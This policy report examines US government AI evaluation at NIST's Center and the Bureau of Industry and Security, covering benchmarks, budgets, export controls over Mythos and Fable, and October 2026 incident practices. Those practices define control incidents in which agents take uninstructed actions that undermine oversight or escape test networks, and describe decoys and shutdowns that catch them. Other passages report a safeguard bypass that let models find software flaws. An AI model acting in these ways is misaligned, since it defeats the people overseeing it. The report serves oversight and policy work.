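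AITE started with three image-analysis tasks, drawn from quantum science, genomics and public safety, and results from one model. None of the tasks measured hacking or weapons skills. The road map in NIST (2026) includes hundreds of tests, full automation, and enough security for sensitive but unclassified government data, but it gives no dates. NIST will test models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, which would not suit a developer about to release a model.

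The Center has its own withheld questions in DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it developed with the company Scale AI under a research agreement from February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the government chose the subject. Experts curated the benchmark's 600 questions, which cover chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. Scale found that models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could have a harmful use, and that they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

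Scale presents DualChem as a way to study *uplift*, the help a model gives a person beyond what that person could do alone. The score is only indirect evidence of uplift. A model that answers 67% of the questions correctly has considerable knowledge of chemistry, but a novice using it might be unable to tell the right answers from the wrong ones or carry out the steps in a laboratory. Testers could measure uplift directly by giving the same task to two similar groups, only one of which could use the model, and comparing the results. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the Center published draft guidance on evaluating uplift in November 2026 and asked for comments by 22 February.

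Keeping test questions secret from the developer is harder when the model is closed, because testers must either obtain the weights or send their questions to the developer's computers, where the developer could record them. OpenMined's work on confidential evaluation could help by letting the two sides run a test without the testers revealing their questions or the developer revealing its weights.

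### The October 2026 incident practices

In October 2026 the Center issued guidance with CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) recommends ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The practices cover preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents.

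The document defines a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise human oversight or the operator's limits on its task. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment on its own initiative has caused a control incident. If a criminal tricked the agent into paying, the agencies would treat the payment as instructed, and the problem would mainly be ordinary cybersecurity. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident.

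Operators should give an agent only the access it needs, preferably with a strict list of permitted network connections, and should expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. According to National Law Review's summary, operators should then place decoys that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area, shut down affected runs automatically, and check before resuming that the repaired controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. If the incident happened during training, they should also ensure that the recovery does not make similar behaviour harder to detect later.

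The practice on notifying the government is the most useful one for a unit that measures capabilities. The agencies ask companies, after making any legally required reports, to voluntarily tell the Center and the NSA about control incidents and near-misses, including why the agent acted as it did. An agent that escapes from a test network has shown an ability that evaluators may not have thought to test. But companies can withhold embarrassing incidents, so a rise in reports might mean that agents have become more dangerous or only that companies have become more open.

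### The AI Action Plan's assignments

The incident practices partly fulfil one assignment in the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The table covers the assignments most directly related to measuring AI.

| Assignment | Status in late 2026 | Work so far |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate frontier models for national-security risks | Begun, with no natural end | Agreements with five developers and more than 40 evaluations by May |
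| Evaluate Chinese frontier models, including for agreement with Communist Party positions | Begun, with no natural end | Assessments of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai |
| Publish guidelines for agencies that evaluate AI | Begun | Draft practices for benchmarks and the partnership with the General Services Administration |
| Convene the NIST AI Consortium to develop new measurements | Begun | A consortium group on agents gave feedback on the incident practices |
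| Bring AI into incident-response guidance | First document done, main update planned | The October practices |
| Recruit leading AI researchers | Mostly unfunded | A request for 34 new posts in fiscal year 2027 |

The plan also gave NIST a task that has little to do with measuring capabilities. It told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that use AI.

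*Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock 2025) welcomed the plan's section on evaluating national-security risks but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. Agencies have carried out much of the plan with very little money, some of it from a $10 million Technology Modernization Fund loan. NIST had committed $6.2 million of the loan by the spring of 2026, according to the Fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future*. The loan is a fixed sum for a project that began in July 2024, so it cannot support testing that has to continue every year.

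### Is NIST the right host?

One argument for NIST is its experience with measurement. Its staff know how to design a fair comparison and state the uncertainty in a result. Evaluators often need these skills, and an enforcement agency might have to develop them from scratch. NIST can also invite rival companies to take part in the same tests without favouring any of them.

Developers may also share more with NIST because it has no enforcement powers. A regulator could penalize a company that disclosed a dangerous flaw, whereas NIST can only help fix it. The five agreements are consistent with this argument but do not prove it, because the companies signed or renegotiated them under an administration that was considering compulsory reviews. They may have trusted NIST, or simply preferred working with it to facing those reviews.

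The main argument against NIST is this same lack of power. It can test unreleased models only if developers agree. None of the six duties that NIST lists for the Center gives it a say over a model's release or an export licence. Other agencies can join its tests through TRAINS, but the arrangement doesn't oblige them to act on the results.

NIST can still influence companies indirectly. The lawyers writing in National Law Review expect the October practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and expect the definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. If they are right, ignoring the voluntary guidance could count against a company in court. That would take years, though, and would not help an official who has to decide this month whether a model is safe to release.

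Speed is another weakness. The Action Plan called for incident guidance in July 2025. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) set out the problem at a NIST workshop in May 2026, and the practices came out in October, nearly 15 months after the plan. NIST also intends to revise its core guide to incident response but has set no deadlines, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The comment period alone for the uplift draft lasts 90 days. If time horizons double every four months, as UK AISI found in its study of hacking, they grow by about two-thirds in that time.

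Slow consultation is less harmful for methods than for tests, because methods go out of date more slowly. The best way to compare two groups of people will probably be much the same in 2028, even if every question in the study has changed. The more than 400 people at NIST's May workshop also probably caught problems that a small team would have missed. NIST's usual pace is therefore acceptable for writing guidance, but evaluators need to be able to work before the guidance is finished. The Center and UK AISI completed their joint assessment of Kimi K3 within days, which suggests that evaluators can do this.

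A less obvious problem is that the Center has to promote AI as well as test it. A March presentation from NIST (2026) listed five focus areas, starting with helping AI spread throughout the American economy. The Center must also oppose foreign regulation that it considers burdensome. An alarming finding about an American model could make both jobs harder, so the Center's managers have some reason to play it down.

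Officials disagree about which part of the Center's work should come first. At a House hearing in January 2026, Representative Obernolte said its evaluations were "essential in creating a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators," MeriTalk reported. Sectoral regulators are agencies that each oversee one part of the economy. A medical device regulator, for instance, could use the Center's methods to test a diagnostic model instead of building its own laboratory. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, also supported putting the Center into law but wanted it to concentrate on standards, which he considered NIST's real strength.

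The following month, the Center began a large project of the kind Kratsios favoured. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes plans for industry-led standards, openly developed protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. This work could be valuable, since a hospital cannot safely give an outside agent access to its records without knowing whose agent it is. But officials would have learned nothing from it about what Mythos could do. By May the administration itself had expanded pre-release testing, so Kratsios's emphasis on standards already looked too narrow. Obernolte's toolbox is closer to what the government needs, although sector regulators would also have to hire people who could use it.

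NIST seems a good host for the testing. Moving the Center to a regulator would give it more power to get access, but might make developers less candid and would disrupt a unit that has already changed its name twice. Obernolte told the hearing it was unhealthy for every new administration to create a new agency. Congress could instead leave the testing at NIST and give another agency the power to require access when a developer refuses.

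### What a larger role would add

**Continuous testing of open and foreign models** is the easiest task to expand, because anyone can download an open-weight model without the developer's consent. The Center already assesses some of these models when they appear, but the results go out of date as users retrain the models and build better tools for them. A larger unit could run a fixed set of tests on each important model at release and repeat them every few months. Testing 20 models four times a year, with 20 runs on each of five simulated networks, would take 8,000 runs and cost about $680,000 at UK AISI's price of roughly $85 per run. The Center could then warn CISA when a model that couldn't break into a company network in March became able to do so by September.

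Nobody can withdraw published weights, so such a warning would mainly help defenders. Closed foreign models would be harder to test, because the Center would have to use the public version with its safeguards on, and the developer could block the Center's accounts.

NIST could hire a team of five forecasters for about $2.3 million a year, at IFP's average cost per employee. They would have access to results from unreleased models and, if companies cooperated, reports of near-misses. They could build a track record quickly by predicting the results of each evaluation before the testers ran it. Ten predictions for each of 40 evaluations would give 400 scored forecasts, although the results for any one model would be closely related. Officials could then check whether the team predicted better than a simple trend line before relying on its forecasts for the following year.

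Forecasting suits NIST less well than testing does. A measurement agency protects its reputation by publishing only what it can support, but forecasts specific enough to be useful will probably be wrong sometimes. A forecasting team at NIST would need permission to publish probabilities that might look foolish a year later.

**Reference methods.** NIST sells samples of materials whose composition it has carefully measured, which laboratories test to check the accuracy of their instruments. It could do something similar for AI evaluation by publishing a set of tasks, an open-weight model, and the score the model gets when testers elicit its abilities well. A private evaluator whose set-up gave the same model a much lower score would know there was a problem with the set-up before using it to test a new model.

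NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced preliminary practices for testing language models and agents, and NIST has published statistical methods for analysing the results. Those methods can estimate the uncertainty in a score more precisely than the simple averages many evaluators use, but only if the evaluator specifies the statistical model correctly, as Executive Gov notes. In August, NIST (2026) sought comments on a further draft from groups including procurement specialists and business decision-makers, who have to judge a report without having run the test.

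Reference methods would also let the government use outside evaluators more safely. Scale says it could build benchmarks like DualChem in any field the government cares about, and that officials should analyse the results and make the decisions. Scale has a commercial interest in that arrangement, but it could work if the Center can check a contractor's tests. Without that check, the government would have to trust the contractor instead of the developer.

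## What could the Bureau of Industry and Security add?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could add records of where advanced chips go and the legal power to demand information from developers, which NIST can only request. But BIS has little expertise in testing models, and its staff already struggle to police the chip trade. It would therefore be more useful collecting information for the Center than acting as a second testing agency.

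### Powers that NIST lacks

BIS's licensing power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy also review licence applications. BIS keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies that American firms may not supply without a licence.

BIS can act faster by sending an *is-informed letter*, a private notice to one company that a particular transaction now needs a licence, even if the published regulations did not require one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before publishing a broader rule.

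The bureau also has agents who investigate violations. Its enforcement chief told Congress that BIS handles both civil and criminal enforcement of the controls on dual-use technology, which has civilian and military uses (Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, testified that its penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025 (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*).

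BIS's power to survey industry comes from the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect a company's records and premises, and take sworn testimony. Presidents have delegated this power to Commerce, which passed it to BIS. The bureau normally uses it to ask companies in industries that matter to national defence about their production, finances and supply chains. The government must keep the answers confidential unless the President decides that withholding them would harm national defence.

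The survey power is probably the most valuable of these for evaluating AI. BIS could use it to obtain a developer's test results even if the developer never planned to sell the model abroad, whereas export licensing applies only when something leaves the country or reaches a foreign national.

### The 2024 reporting rule

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required the Commerce Secretary to make developers of potentially dangerous models report regularly to the government. BIS began in January 2024 with a compulsory survey of companies it had identified as building or planning such models. In September it proposed a permanent reporting system (Federal Register, 2024).

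Under the proposal, an American company would have had to report if it carried out, or planned within six months, a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition. A company would also have had to report any computing cluster (a group of linked machines) that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. At full theoretical speed, the smallest reportable cluster could complete the smallest reportable training run in

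10²⁶ / 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds,

or about 12 days. Real training runs use only part of a cluster's theoretical speed, and at 40% the run would take 29 days. BIS would therefore have known about any American cluster that could train such a model in roughly a month, even if its owner had not yet planned to.

BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, a light burden for firms that could afford such clusters.

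Companies would have notified BIS every quarter of what they planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent each company questions, with 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover the company's training activities, who held the model's weights, how the company protected the training and the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. BIS was particularly interested in whether a model could help someone obtain biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself.

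This schedule was too slow for a warning system. A company that decided on 16 April to start a large run in May would not have had to tell BIS until 15 July, and its answers could have arrived a month or more after that. None of the deadlines depended on the planned release date, so BIS might have received the test results after the model's release. The rule also relied on developers' own tests, which it did not require them to run. It would have made developers disclose what they knew, but the government would still have needed the Center to check it.

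The legal basis was also open to challenge. The Defense Production Act concerns industry's ability to support national defence, so BIS argued that military suppliers would build frontier models into their products and that the government had to know whether those models were safe and reliable. This argument is less plausible for a chatbot that might help a terrorist than for a model that steers a missile, although BIS argued that the defence industry had to prepare for such threats too.

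BIS had not finalised the rule by mid-November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and there is no sign that BIS has pursued the rule since. The survey power comes from the Act, so a President could order similar reports without a new law, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act.

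### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

While the order was still in force, the Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* proposed making BIS a clearinghouse for reports of dangerous capabilities. Developers would have to report their test results for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Center's testers, independent researchers and others could also report dangerous capabilities they found. Congress would shield companies' trade secrets from public-records requests and protect employees who came forward.

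An office in BIS would sort the reports by urgency and send each one to the agency responsible for that kind of threat. That agency would lead a working group of officials, companies and civil society organisations, which would verify the report and plan a response. For example, a developer might find that its new model can break into simulated computer systems without help. BIS would pass the report to CISA, which would check the claim and arrange for infrastructure companies to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. If a threat could kill hundreds or thousands of people, the President and the National Security Council would coordinate the response.

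The Federation estimated that the office would need $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. That would pay for about 18 people at IFP's average cost of roughly $450,000 per employee. With 1,000 reports a year, each person would handle about one a week. That seems enough time to decide where a report should go, but the estimate does not cover the agencies that would have to verify the report and respond.

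Such a clearinghouse might have helped the government respond faster to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the limited release, yet CISA did not get full access until June. With a clearinghouse, CISA would have known in April that it was responsible for checking the claims, and could have asked for access immediately.

The case for putting the clearinghouse in BIS has weakened, because the Federation chose BIS partly for the developers' reports it was receiving under the 2023 order, and it no longer receives them. BIS still knows a lot about AI hardware and has contacts among computing providers. This would help it work out who can train a powerful model, but not whether a model's answers about a pathogen are dangerous. The Federation lists the Center as an alternative host, partly because NIST is not a regulator.

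### The Senate's review office

Another proposal would have given a new office in Commerce, separate from BIS and NIST, the power to block a model. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) on 19 December 2024. The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office under a Senate-confirmed Under Secretary, authorized $50 million for it, and let it pay up to 50 employees outside the normal civil service scales.

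The bill covered models that were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and were either general-purpose or specialised in fields such as biology or hacking. The office would have designed a test of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The test would have measured each risk against what a person could do without the model. This difference is called uplift, and the Center's later guidance also concerns it. Each developer would have run the test itself and sent the office the results before deploying its model. The office could then have spent up to 90 days reviewing the results and asked for more material.

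If the office found that the developer had not reduced these risks enough, it could have prohibited deployment. It would have had to explain its decision, and the developer could have requested another review or appealed to the Secretary of Commerce. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to ten years. Other violations would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day.

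The bill had a clearer procedure than any existing power over AI models, but it had gaps. The decision would have depended on a test run by the developer, whose staff might not have tried hard to get the model to do something dangerous. The ban also covered only access outside the company, so a developer could have kept using a prohibited model internally. The bill lapsed when Congress adjourned, about two weeks after the senators introduced it.

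### Eighteen days of export controls

Without a law like S. 5616, the government used export controls when it wanted to stop a model in June 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signed an order for a voluntary process in which developers share models with the government before release |
| 12 June | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone |
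| 23 June | An Anthropic customer sued the government |
| 26 June | Commerce let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce ended the licence requirement for both models |

The 12 June order was an is-informed letter that Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, it cut off all its customers.

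Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter mentioned a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could use the models. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way around the models' safeguards. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises public reports that an American company had told senior officials that researchers could use such a method to make the models find unknown software flaws and write attacks.

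The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this at a House hearing in July, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said assessing models was the Center's role. He said no other department had to approve the letter, although State, Defense and Energy review ordinary licence applications.

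Anthropic argued that the weaknesses were minor and that other models had them too. Testers could have checked both claims by applying the same method to several companies' models and measuring what each could then do. If a rival model was equally dangerous, restricting only Anthropic's would have done little to stop an attacker. Commerce published no such comparison when it acted, so outsiders could not tell whether the order was prudent or arbitrary.

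The legal basis was also doubtful. Lutnick cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act on interim controls for emerging technologies, and a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. But the letter covered foreigners from every country, and it treated access to a model as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user never receives the software or the technology behind it.

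Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how Commerce might defend its position. Access could let a foreign developer copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means sending the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. But a skilled engineer can likewise partly reconstruct a program's source code from its compiled version, and under the export regulations, showing that version to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export. The article concludes that the order's legal backing was "novel and uncertain".

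Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on procedures for these and future models, according to DW. These commitments cover the company's conduct but don't specify what a model must be unable to do, or how well its safeguards must work, before it can be sold. Lutnick also kept the right to reimpose the controls. Another developer could not have told from these terms whether its next model would be acceptable.

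Acting by letter does have advantages. If the bypass had been as dangerous as officials feared, a 90-day review like the one in S. 5616 would have been far too slow once the models were on sale. The threat of another letter also gives companies a reason to cooperate with voluntary testing. Kessler told the House that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". On the day of the partial release, another developer said that, at the government's request, it was giving its new models to a small group of trusted partners first.

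But the government could have acted just as quickly while restricting less and explaining more. Commerce cut off American defenders along with foreign spies, then spent two weeks deciding who should regain access to Mythos 5. If officials had agreed in advance on a test and a list of essential users, they could have restricted the model to those users on the first day. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could eventually publish a control with technical criteria that apply to every developer, once it knows which features of a model cause concern.

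BIS has since moved further from a published standard. In November 2026 it removed the only listed export control on model weights, which the Biden administration had introduced in January 2025 and nobody had enforced, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. If Commerce wants to keep a particular model from foreigners again, it will probably have to send another letter.

### What chip records could add to a forecast

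BIS's licensing files could help forecasters estimate how large a model a foreign developer is able to train. If the developer has N chips that each perform s operations per second, and uses a share u of that speed for t seconds, it can carry out

N × s × u × t

operations. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe licensing records showing that by 11 May 2026 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. Suppose Tencent received all of these, each performed 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the company used them at 40% of full speed for 90 days. It could then train a model with about 4.7 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly five times the threshold in the 2024 reporting rule. An analyst could compare that with the computing behind existing American models to estimate what Tencent's might be able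 to do.

Licence and sales records can be misleading measures of Chinese computing power. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had stopped sending its H200 chips to China. A forecaster who assumed that every licensed chip had been delivered would have greatly overestimated Chinese computing power. Smuggling leads to underestimates. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and a major Nvidia customer, faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. If the allegations are true, sales records would have credited a Singapore company with computing power that Chinese developers were using.

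A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November should improve the records. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that they know rents out the computing power of more than roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips to companies based in China and certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. With these records, the Center's analysts could estimate how much computing power Chinese developers rent abroad, which they cannot determine from chip shipments alone.

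### A stretched agency

BIS may not be able to take on much more. Kessler told Congress that its enforcement officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle", with 299 positions and only 25 officers overseas. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, pointed out in a July 2026 letter that BIS took an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025, up from 38 in 2023 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). At that pace, processing a report of a dangerous model would have taken more than three times as long as the whole Mythos and Fable episode.

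The Megaspeed case suggests that more staff would not solve every problem. Commerce agents investigated the company for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the department then passed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to a New York Times account that Lau and colleagues summarise. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026.

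Political choices also affect what BIS does. Warren cited reports that it had declined to add more than 100 companies to the Entity List after officials flagged them as security risks. BIS's announcement of the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) presents this as evidence of a split within the government. Even if a reporting system in BIS collected useful warnings, the bureau's leaders could therefore choose not to act on them.

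BIS also has little of the expertise needed to test models. It has asked for 38 more positions for engineers and other specialists, but these hires would work on licensing and technical assessments for enforcement cases. Hiring a second set of model testers would make little sense when the Center already struggles to recruit its own.

Companies may also tell an enforcement agency less. The 2024 rule provided for confidentiality but did not separate the staff who would read the reports from BIS's enforcement agents. After June 2026, a developer that discovers a way around its safeguards has good reason to fear that telling BIS will lead to another shutdown. This is a serious objection to having BIS collect voluntary reports. It applies less to compulsory reports, because a company that hides a test result it must disclose is breaking the law.

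### BIS collects, the Center tests

The sensible arrangement is for BIS to gather what companies must disclose and for the Center to work out what it means.

| Situation | BIS | The Center |
|---|---|---|
| A developer plans a large training run | Receives the compulsory notice and passes it on | Plans its tests and forecasts the model's abilities |
| A model is nearly ready for release | Requires the developer's own test results if it will not share them | Tests the model and compares the results |
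| A foreign developer expands | Supplies chip and data-centre records | Estimates what the developer could train |
| A model appears too dangerous to export | Decides whether to require a licence | Reports what the model can do, and how sure it is |

Voluntary reports should go to the Center, which already asks companies for them under the October incident practices. BIS would then need only a small team. If 15 companies each filed four notices a year, the team would handle 60, though more companies have probably passed the 2024 threshold since then. Staff outside the enforcement unit should read the notices and send them to the Center within a few days. Companies should also have to file notice a fixed time before releasing a model, so that the Center has time to test it.

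This arrangement would not guarantee access to every model. The Defense Production Act lets BIS demand information and inspect property, but it is unclear whether BIS could use the Act to make a developer let the Center test an unreleased model. Congress would probably have to grant that power explicitly.

Commerce could start with export decisions, because BIS and the Center answer to the same Secretary. It could publish a rule requiring a licence for a model if, with its safeguards bypassed, it completes a named cyber range in at least half its attempts and no model already available abroad can do the same. In an emergency, BIS could still send a letter first, but the letter would lapse after ten days unless the Center's tests supported it. The Center and UK AISI assessed Kimi K3 within days, so a first result within ten days is realistic.

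## Who has proposed to pay for it, and where does the money stand?

As of early December 2026, Congress had not provided any new money for the Center, and a stopgap law was still funding it at roughly its old level of $10 million. The President had requested $27 million for fiscal year 2027, and Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the main bills on the Center, wanted closer to $100 million a year. BIS is likely to get a far larger increase, but neither the House nor the Senate spending bill sets aside any of that money for assessing AI models.

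### The Center's budget

| Fiscal year | President's request | House | Senate | Enacted | Technology Modernization Fund loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | — | — | — | $10 million | None |
| 2025 | — | — | — | $10 million | About $5 million |
| 2026 | — | — | — | Up to $10 million | About $5 million |
| 2027 | $27 million | No sum in the committee's bill | No sum in the committee's summary | Nothing by 3 December | None |

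Dashes mark figures missing from the sources named below. The loan was for $10 million over two years, which the table splits equally. According to FedScoop, the $10 million for 2026 equalled what the Center had received in each of the two previous years.

The request for 2027 would nearly triple the appropriation. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a July hearing, about $11 million of the increase would pay for evaluating American and foreign systems, including their weaknesses and the threats they pose to national security. Another $5 million would go to researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models, and to promoting models that protect free speech and "American values". The rest, just under $1 million, is an adjustment to existing costs.

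The administration wants to expand the Center while cutting the rest of NIST. The agency's budget would fall from $1,847 million to $854 million. About two-thirds of that cut is to earmarks, one-off projects that members of Congress had added in 2026. Excluding earmarks, NIST's main research account would still shrink by 14%, from $844 million to $729 million. Quantum research would lose $28 million and biology-related work $19 million. NIST's spending on AI would rise by $17 million to $73 million, but nearly all the increase would go to the Center, and funding for the agency's other AI work would stay at about $46 million.

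The cut to biology could affect the Center directly, since none of its 34 requested posts is clearly for a biologist. If NIST lost biologists whom the Center consults, the Center would have to spend part of the new money replacing their help.

In May the House Appropriations Committee approved *H.R. 8845* (2026), which would give NIST's research account $1 billion. Earmarks take up $275 million of this. The remaining $725 million, a figure the committee's Democrats also cite, is slightly less than the President requested. NIST could therefore spend $27 million on the Center only by making cuts elsewhere about as large as those the administration proposed.

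Susan Collins, chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, released a draft in November. Its summary, the committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for all of NIST, about $250 million more than the President requested. The Center would therefore probably compete less with NIST's other research for money. The summary names AI as one of the fields the money should support but gives no separate figure for it.

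The Center could still receive money even though these documents give no figure for it. In 2026 Congress set the Center's funding in an explanatory statement, which tells agencies how to divide the larger amounts in a spending law.

Support for a bigger budget also comes from outside the administration. In an April letter posted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), House members urged the appropriations committee to provide "full resourcing" for NIST's AI work. OpenAI has also asked for more money and support for the Center, according to an Associated Press report retold in 24-ore's *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*.

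OpenAI's support is useful because it is one of the companies whose models the Center tests. But OpenAI also has an interest in the funding, because a better-staffed Center is more likely to finish testing a model before its planned release date, and more money would not give the Center power to delay the release.

### A floor for NIST and a ceiling for the Center

Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the 2026 explanatory statement, in which Congress provides "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement science, and "up to" $10 million to expand this work through the Center. Congress therefore set a minimum for NIST's AI spending but only a maximum for the Center, which could receive less than $10 million.

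If A is what NIST spends on AI and C is the part it spends through the Center, the two limits are

A ≥ $55 million and 0 ≤ C ≤ $10 million.

Congress guaranteed money for NIST's AI research in general but not for testing frontier models. NIST must spend at least $55 million on AI, but it could spend none of that through the Center. If it spent the full $10 million allowed for the Center, it would still have to spend at least $45 million on other AI work, assuming that the $10 million counts towards the $55 million.

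Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that the 2026 law allotted "up to" $55 million for NIST's AI work. Under that wording, NIST could have spent nothing on it.

A ceiling leaves the Center's funding vulnerable if its findings displease the officials who control its budget. The 2026 law offers some protection, because agencies may not cut a listed programme without the approval of the appropriations committees. But it is unclear what counts as a cut when the listed amount is only a maximum. The ceiling also makes it harder to respond to unexpected developments. When Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, NIST could not have raised the Center's share of the appropriation above $10 million without further approval from Congress.

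Congress could fix this by providing "no less than" $27 million. The main drawback is that NIST would have to reserve that money for the Center even if hiring went slowly and the Center could not yet spend it well. This is a minor problem under the House bill, which lets NIST keep its research money until it is spent, so the Center could use any leftover money the following year.

### The larger increase for BIS

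| Fiscal year | President's request | House | Senate | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $223 million | — | — | $191 million |
| 2026 | — | — | $211 million | $235 million |
| 2027 | $450 million | $450 million | $414.2 million | Nothing by 3 December |

For 2027 the President asked Congress to raise the budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) by $215 million, or 91.5%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). That is 13 times the increase he requested for the Center. The House committee agreed to the full amount. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill (2026) provides $36 million less but would still more than double BIS's 2025 funding.

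The House and Senate bills identify no money specifically for assessing AI models. They fund "export administration and national security activities" in general. The Senate committee's summary of the 2027 bill says that BIS should protect advanced technologies from foreign adversaries, and its summary of the 2026 law mentions enforcing export controls.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's more detailed instructions also did not require BIS to test what AI models can do. In *Senate Report 119-44*, which accompanied its 2026 bill, the committee told BIS to study Chinese laser sensors, gene-edited crops and equipment that connects solar panels to the electricity grid. On AI, it urged the Commerce Department to balance commercial interests with national security after withdrawing a rule on AI exports. It also asked for a plan to reward people who report illegal exports, including exports of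 AI chips.

BIS could still spend some of its money on this, because the permitted purposes are broad. For example, the Federation of American Scientists proposed a clearinghouse for reports of dangerous capabilities, which would cost $8 million a year, less than 2% of the Senate figure. But the bureau's leaders would have to choose it over catching chip smugglers, the main argument for the increase. Americans for Responsible Innovation says underfunding at BIS has contributed to widespread smuggling. If Congress wants BIS to collect information about models, it should say so in the explanatory statement and give an amount.

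### Bills that would put the Center into law

Several bills would authorize spending on the Center, but none would appropriate any money.

| Bill | Sponsors | Sum for the Center | Main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Obernolte | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | The Center evaluates security risks and supports voluntary standards | House Science Committee approved it in June; no floor vote reported |
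| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Obernolte and Lori Trahan | $100 million a year, 2027 to 2029, by one press account | Puts the Center into law, adds rules on frontier models and overrides many state AI laws | Discussion draft from June |
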